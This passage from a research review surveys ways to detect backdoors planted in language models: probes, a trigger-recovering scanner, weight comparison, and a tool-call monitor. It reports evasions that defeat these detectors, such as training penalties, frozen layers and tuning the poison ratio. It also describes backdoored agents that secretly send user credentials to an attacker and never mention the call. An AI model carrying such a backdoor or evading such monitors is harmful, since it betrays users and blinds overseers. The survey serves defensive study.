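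Two papers studied triggers that switch a model's language. *LLM Forensics* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, on models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from control prompts almost perfectly, but they did not necessarily control the behavior, so switching them off could leave the backdoor working. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that the trigger's signal passes through part of the network in directions at right angles to those that normally represent language. A probe built from ordinary English and French text could therefore miss the signal in those layers.

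A developer also can't use a probe to check in advance whether a model has a backdoor, because the probe raises an alarm only when a triggered prompt arrives. It is therefore useful for monitoring a model in use. An attacker who trains the model could penalize the signal that a known probe reads, but someone who only supplies data has no direct way to do that.

### Recovering the trigger

A developer who wants to check a model for a backdoor before using it has to find the trigger, or something close enough to set off the backdoor. There are too many possible phrases to try them all. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that narrows the search by getting the model to reproduce the poisoned data.

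Chat models use special tokens to mark where each speaker's turn begins. When a prompt contains only the marker that opens the user's turn, the model tends to continue with a request like those in its fine-tuning data. The scanner gives the model this prompt 510 times with different sampling settings. In a test on 12 poisoned models, the outputs matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, and the training examples that turned up most often all contained the trigger.

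The scanner then looks for pieces of text that recur in these outputs and cuts them into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes

γA + δH + ζR

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. A is how much attention the rest of the prompt pays to the candidate, meaning how strongly the model draws on those tokens when it processes later ones. H is the entropy of the model's output, which is low when the output is predictable. R is the log-probability that the model still assigns to its normal answer. A real trigger tends to lower all three, because the model processes it almost separately from the prompt and then produces something predictable and unlike its normal answer. The scanner keeps the ten lowest-scoring candidates and tests whether any of them actually changes the model's behavior.

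The search can succeed without finding the exact trigger, because many backdoors also respond to parts of it. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the behavior about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that entirely different trigger words could also produce harmful answers. But the models that Souly and colleagues poisoned during pretraining usually ignored strings that only resembled the code word. Backdoors from pretraining may therefore be harder to find this way, though the studies also used different behaviors and models.

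The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models that produced a fixed sentence (88%) and in five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. Most misses happened because the trigger was not among the recurring pieces of text or was not among the ten best candidates.

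A developer can run the search without knowing the planted behavior, but needs some idea of what to look for in the final test. For the insecure-code models, Bullwinkel and colleagues used a program that counts security holes. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a LessWrong post, argues that this problem is general. An instruction to answer in Spanish also changes a model's behavior completely, and mechanically it works much like a trigger. A scanner that flagged every phrase with a large effect would produce many false alarms, so the developer has to decide which effects count as harmful.

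The method also assumes that the model has memorized its poison and that the same short trigger appears throughout. A trigger based on meaning breaks both assumptions. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive writing about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and even that one would not have triggered it. This tested the memorization assumption, not the full scanner, which samples differently.

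Poison from pretraining may be equally hard to extract. Bullwinkel and colleagues' models learned their backdoors from chat examples in fine-tuning, and the marker for the user's turn makes the models recite those examples. Hu and colleagues' most effective documents were ordinary prose, and the model trained on billions of other tokens afterward. Nothing suggests that the marker would make it recite those documents. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one defense among several and notes that it works only on models whose files are available.

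### Comparing the weights with a clean model

Khilar looks for the trigger without running the suspect model at all. If fine-tuning has taught a model to respond to a particular token, the weights that process that token should have changed in an unusual way. Let ΔW be the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in a trusted reference, and let x be a token's usual representation at that layer. The size of

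ΔW x

measures how much the fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that token. Every fine-tuned version of a model changes its response to some tokens more than others, so this number alone is nearly useless. In two unrelated clean versions, the rankings of all tokens had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore fine-tunes at least five clean models and computes how many standard deviations each token's score in the suspect model lies above the average for the clean ones.

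On two models with roughly 360 million parameters, the highest-scoring token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. This can't be luck, because the vocabularies held about 50,000 tokens. But an attacker who knew the method could defeat it. One attacker added a training penalty that kept these scores low, which reduced detections from two out of two to zero while the backdoor still worked every time. Another froze the first 13 layers while planting the backdoor, then added random changes of a normal size to those layers, and the method failed on all such models.

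Both evasions require control of the training process, which a data poisoner doesn't have, so the 14 successes are more relevant to data poisoning. However, the models were small, and the trigger appeared in one of every eight training examples. The method also needs a clean original model to compare against, which a developer has if the poison was in the fine-tuning data. If it was in the pretraining data, the original model already contains the backdoor, and the comparison shows only later changes.

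### Watching what an agent does

A backdoored agent can only do harm by acting, so a monitor can check its actions without examining the model. Pallakonda and colleagues built such a monitor for their hidden tool call, which would send the user's credentials to the attacker. The monitor checks whether a given call is dangerous and whether the user's request justifies it, without looking for a backdoor.

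A classifier with 66 million parameters labels each call as safe, worrying or critical. It was trained on 11,671 other tool calls, which did not include the planted one. Critical calls then go to a second language model, the judge, which reads the conversation and decides whether to block them. On 10,007 calls, the classifier alone caught every malicious call but also flagged 16.35% of the legitimate ones. Adding an open model with 2 billion parameters as the judge cut the false-positive rate to 1.73% while still catching every malicious call, with an average delay of about half a second per call. A smaller judge missed two malicious calls that the classifier had caught.

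Every malicious call in the test was the same command in a different conversation, so the 100% figure shows only that the context didn't hide that command. The monitor might not catch others. The false-positive rate is more informative because it is based on thousands of different legitimate commands, but it is high for an agent that works on its own. If errors were independent, an agent that made 50 legitimate calls during a task would have a 58% chance of at least one false alarm.

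Reading the agents' replies would not have revealed the backdoor. In tests without random sampling, none of the backdoored agents told the user about the hidden call. The original model, shown the same call and its result, mentioned it more than 90% of the time. The backdoored agents had learned not to mention the call because each poisoned conversation copied a normal one that had no such call to mention. Standard safety benchmarks didn't distinguish the poisoned agents from clean ones either, since almost none of the questions triggered the backdoor.

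When sampled at a temperature of 2.0, which makes unlikely outputs much more common, the poisoned agents made the hidden call on 2 to 4% of prompts without the trigger. An agent fine-tuned on the clean half of the data never made it in 12,000 tries. At a rate of 2%, about 150 prompts give a 95% chance of seeing the call at least once. The researchers knew which command to look for, but a developer who didn't would need some other way to notice it.

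The attacker can also expose the backdoor by using too much poison relative to clean data. Among successful runs with no more poisoned than clean examples, 31 of 36 agents made the hidden call in at most 2% of ordinary conversations. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. In the earlier regression, too, the task feature contributes more to the output without any trigger as the poison share rises. An attacker who supplies fine-tuning data therefore has to include enough poison for the backdoor to work and enough clean data to keep it hidden, whereas in pretraining the developer already supplies enough clean text.

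### Backdoors that cannot be detected

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a model can contain backdoors that no practical detector can find. The attacker in their proofs is the company that trains the model, such as an outside firm that a bank hires to build a classifier for loan applications. The firm wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few details in it.

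One construction adds a digital signature check to an existing model. A signature is data that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the public key can verify. To get the answer it wants, the firm hides a valid signature in unimportant digits of an application, such as the last digits of the loan amount. Finding any input on which this model differs from the original would require forging a signature, which cryptographers believe no efficient method can do. The guarantee covers only a bank that can query the model but not inspect its inner workings, because someone who could inspect them might notice the signature check.

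The other construction hides the backdoor even from someone with the weights and the training data, but it applies only to simple networks. One kind, random Fourier features, makes its decision from the sign of

Σ aᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

Training adjusts only the numbers aᵢ, while the vectors gᵢ and offsets bᵢ are supposed to be random. In simplified form, a dishonest trainer picks a secret vector s and chooses each gᵢ so that gᵢ · s is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn and reverses its sign, so the decision flips. Distinguishing these vectors from random ones is as hard as the Continuous Learning With Errors problem, which is believed to be intractable because of its connection to hard lattice problems. A similar construction for networks with one hidden layer relies on the hardness of sparse principal component analysis,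 the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

In both cases the attacker chooses the model's structure or its random numbers rather than the data. A data poisoner has to rely on the model learning the backdoor from examples during the developer's training. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that poisoning would probably be detectable, because spectral methods can find the poisoned examples. That reason is weak for pretraining, where a poisoning rate of one document in a million is far too low for those methods.

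Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that an attacker who plants a backdoor only through labeled training examples cannot use a trigger rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Suppose a secret rule decides which inputs are triggers, and the attacker labels examples according to it. If training succeeds, the model follows the rule on new inputs, so the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with the same number of labeled examples could run the same procedure and learn it too.

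Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. The easy rule depended on whether the number in one secret position was large. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models followed this rule with 86 to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85 to 93%. The hard rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, a construction related to lattice problems in cryptography. On this rule, both the attacker's models and the defender's reconstructions stayed near 50%, which is chance. The attacker's models had memorized most of their training examples without learning the rule.

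This result has limited practical use for defenders. A defender needs about as many correctly labeled examples as the attacker used, and someone who has 250 examples of triggered prompts has usually found the trigger already. Kaneko addresses only whether the rule can be reconstructed from such examples, not whether a defender can notice that a backdoor exists. The proof also assumes that the secret reaches the model only through labels. It does not cover documents whose text the attacker has optimized around a secret, as Bouaziz and colleagues did in *Winter Soldier*, although Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has gained cryptographic protection in this way.

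### What has to be concentrated

The methods above differ in whether they need a backdoor to be concentrated in the training data, inside the model or in its trigger.

| Method | Few poisoned examples | Few directions or a localized change | Short, fixed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Trigger reconstruction from memorized poison | Not needed, and more poison probably helps | Partly, for the attention pattern | Needed |
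| Comparison of weights | Not needed | Needed in at least one early layer | Needed |
| Sampling at high temperature | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Monitoring of tool calls | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |

A low poison count does not help any of these methods. Fewer poisoned documents give the model less to memorize, so an attack near the threshold could be harder to reconstruct than one far above it. The reverse is true of tracing, because a large surplus of poisoned documents makes each one's influence harder to measure.

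Triggers based on meaning are the hardest case for methods that examine the model, because they leave no fixed phrase to recover. Das and colleagues suggest that these triggers may also be more diffuse inside the model, since the signal comes from the whole prompt rather than a few tokens. This is still a hypothesis, and a probe might work anyway if the different signals lead to one common direction before the model responds. Monitoring an agent's tool calls avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what triggered the call. It doesn't work for a biased opinion or a subtle flaw in a program, where no single action looks dangerous.
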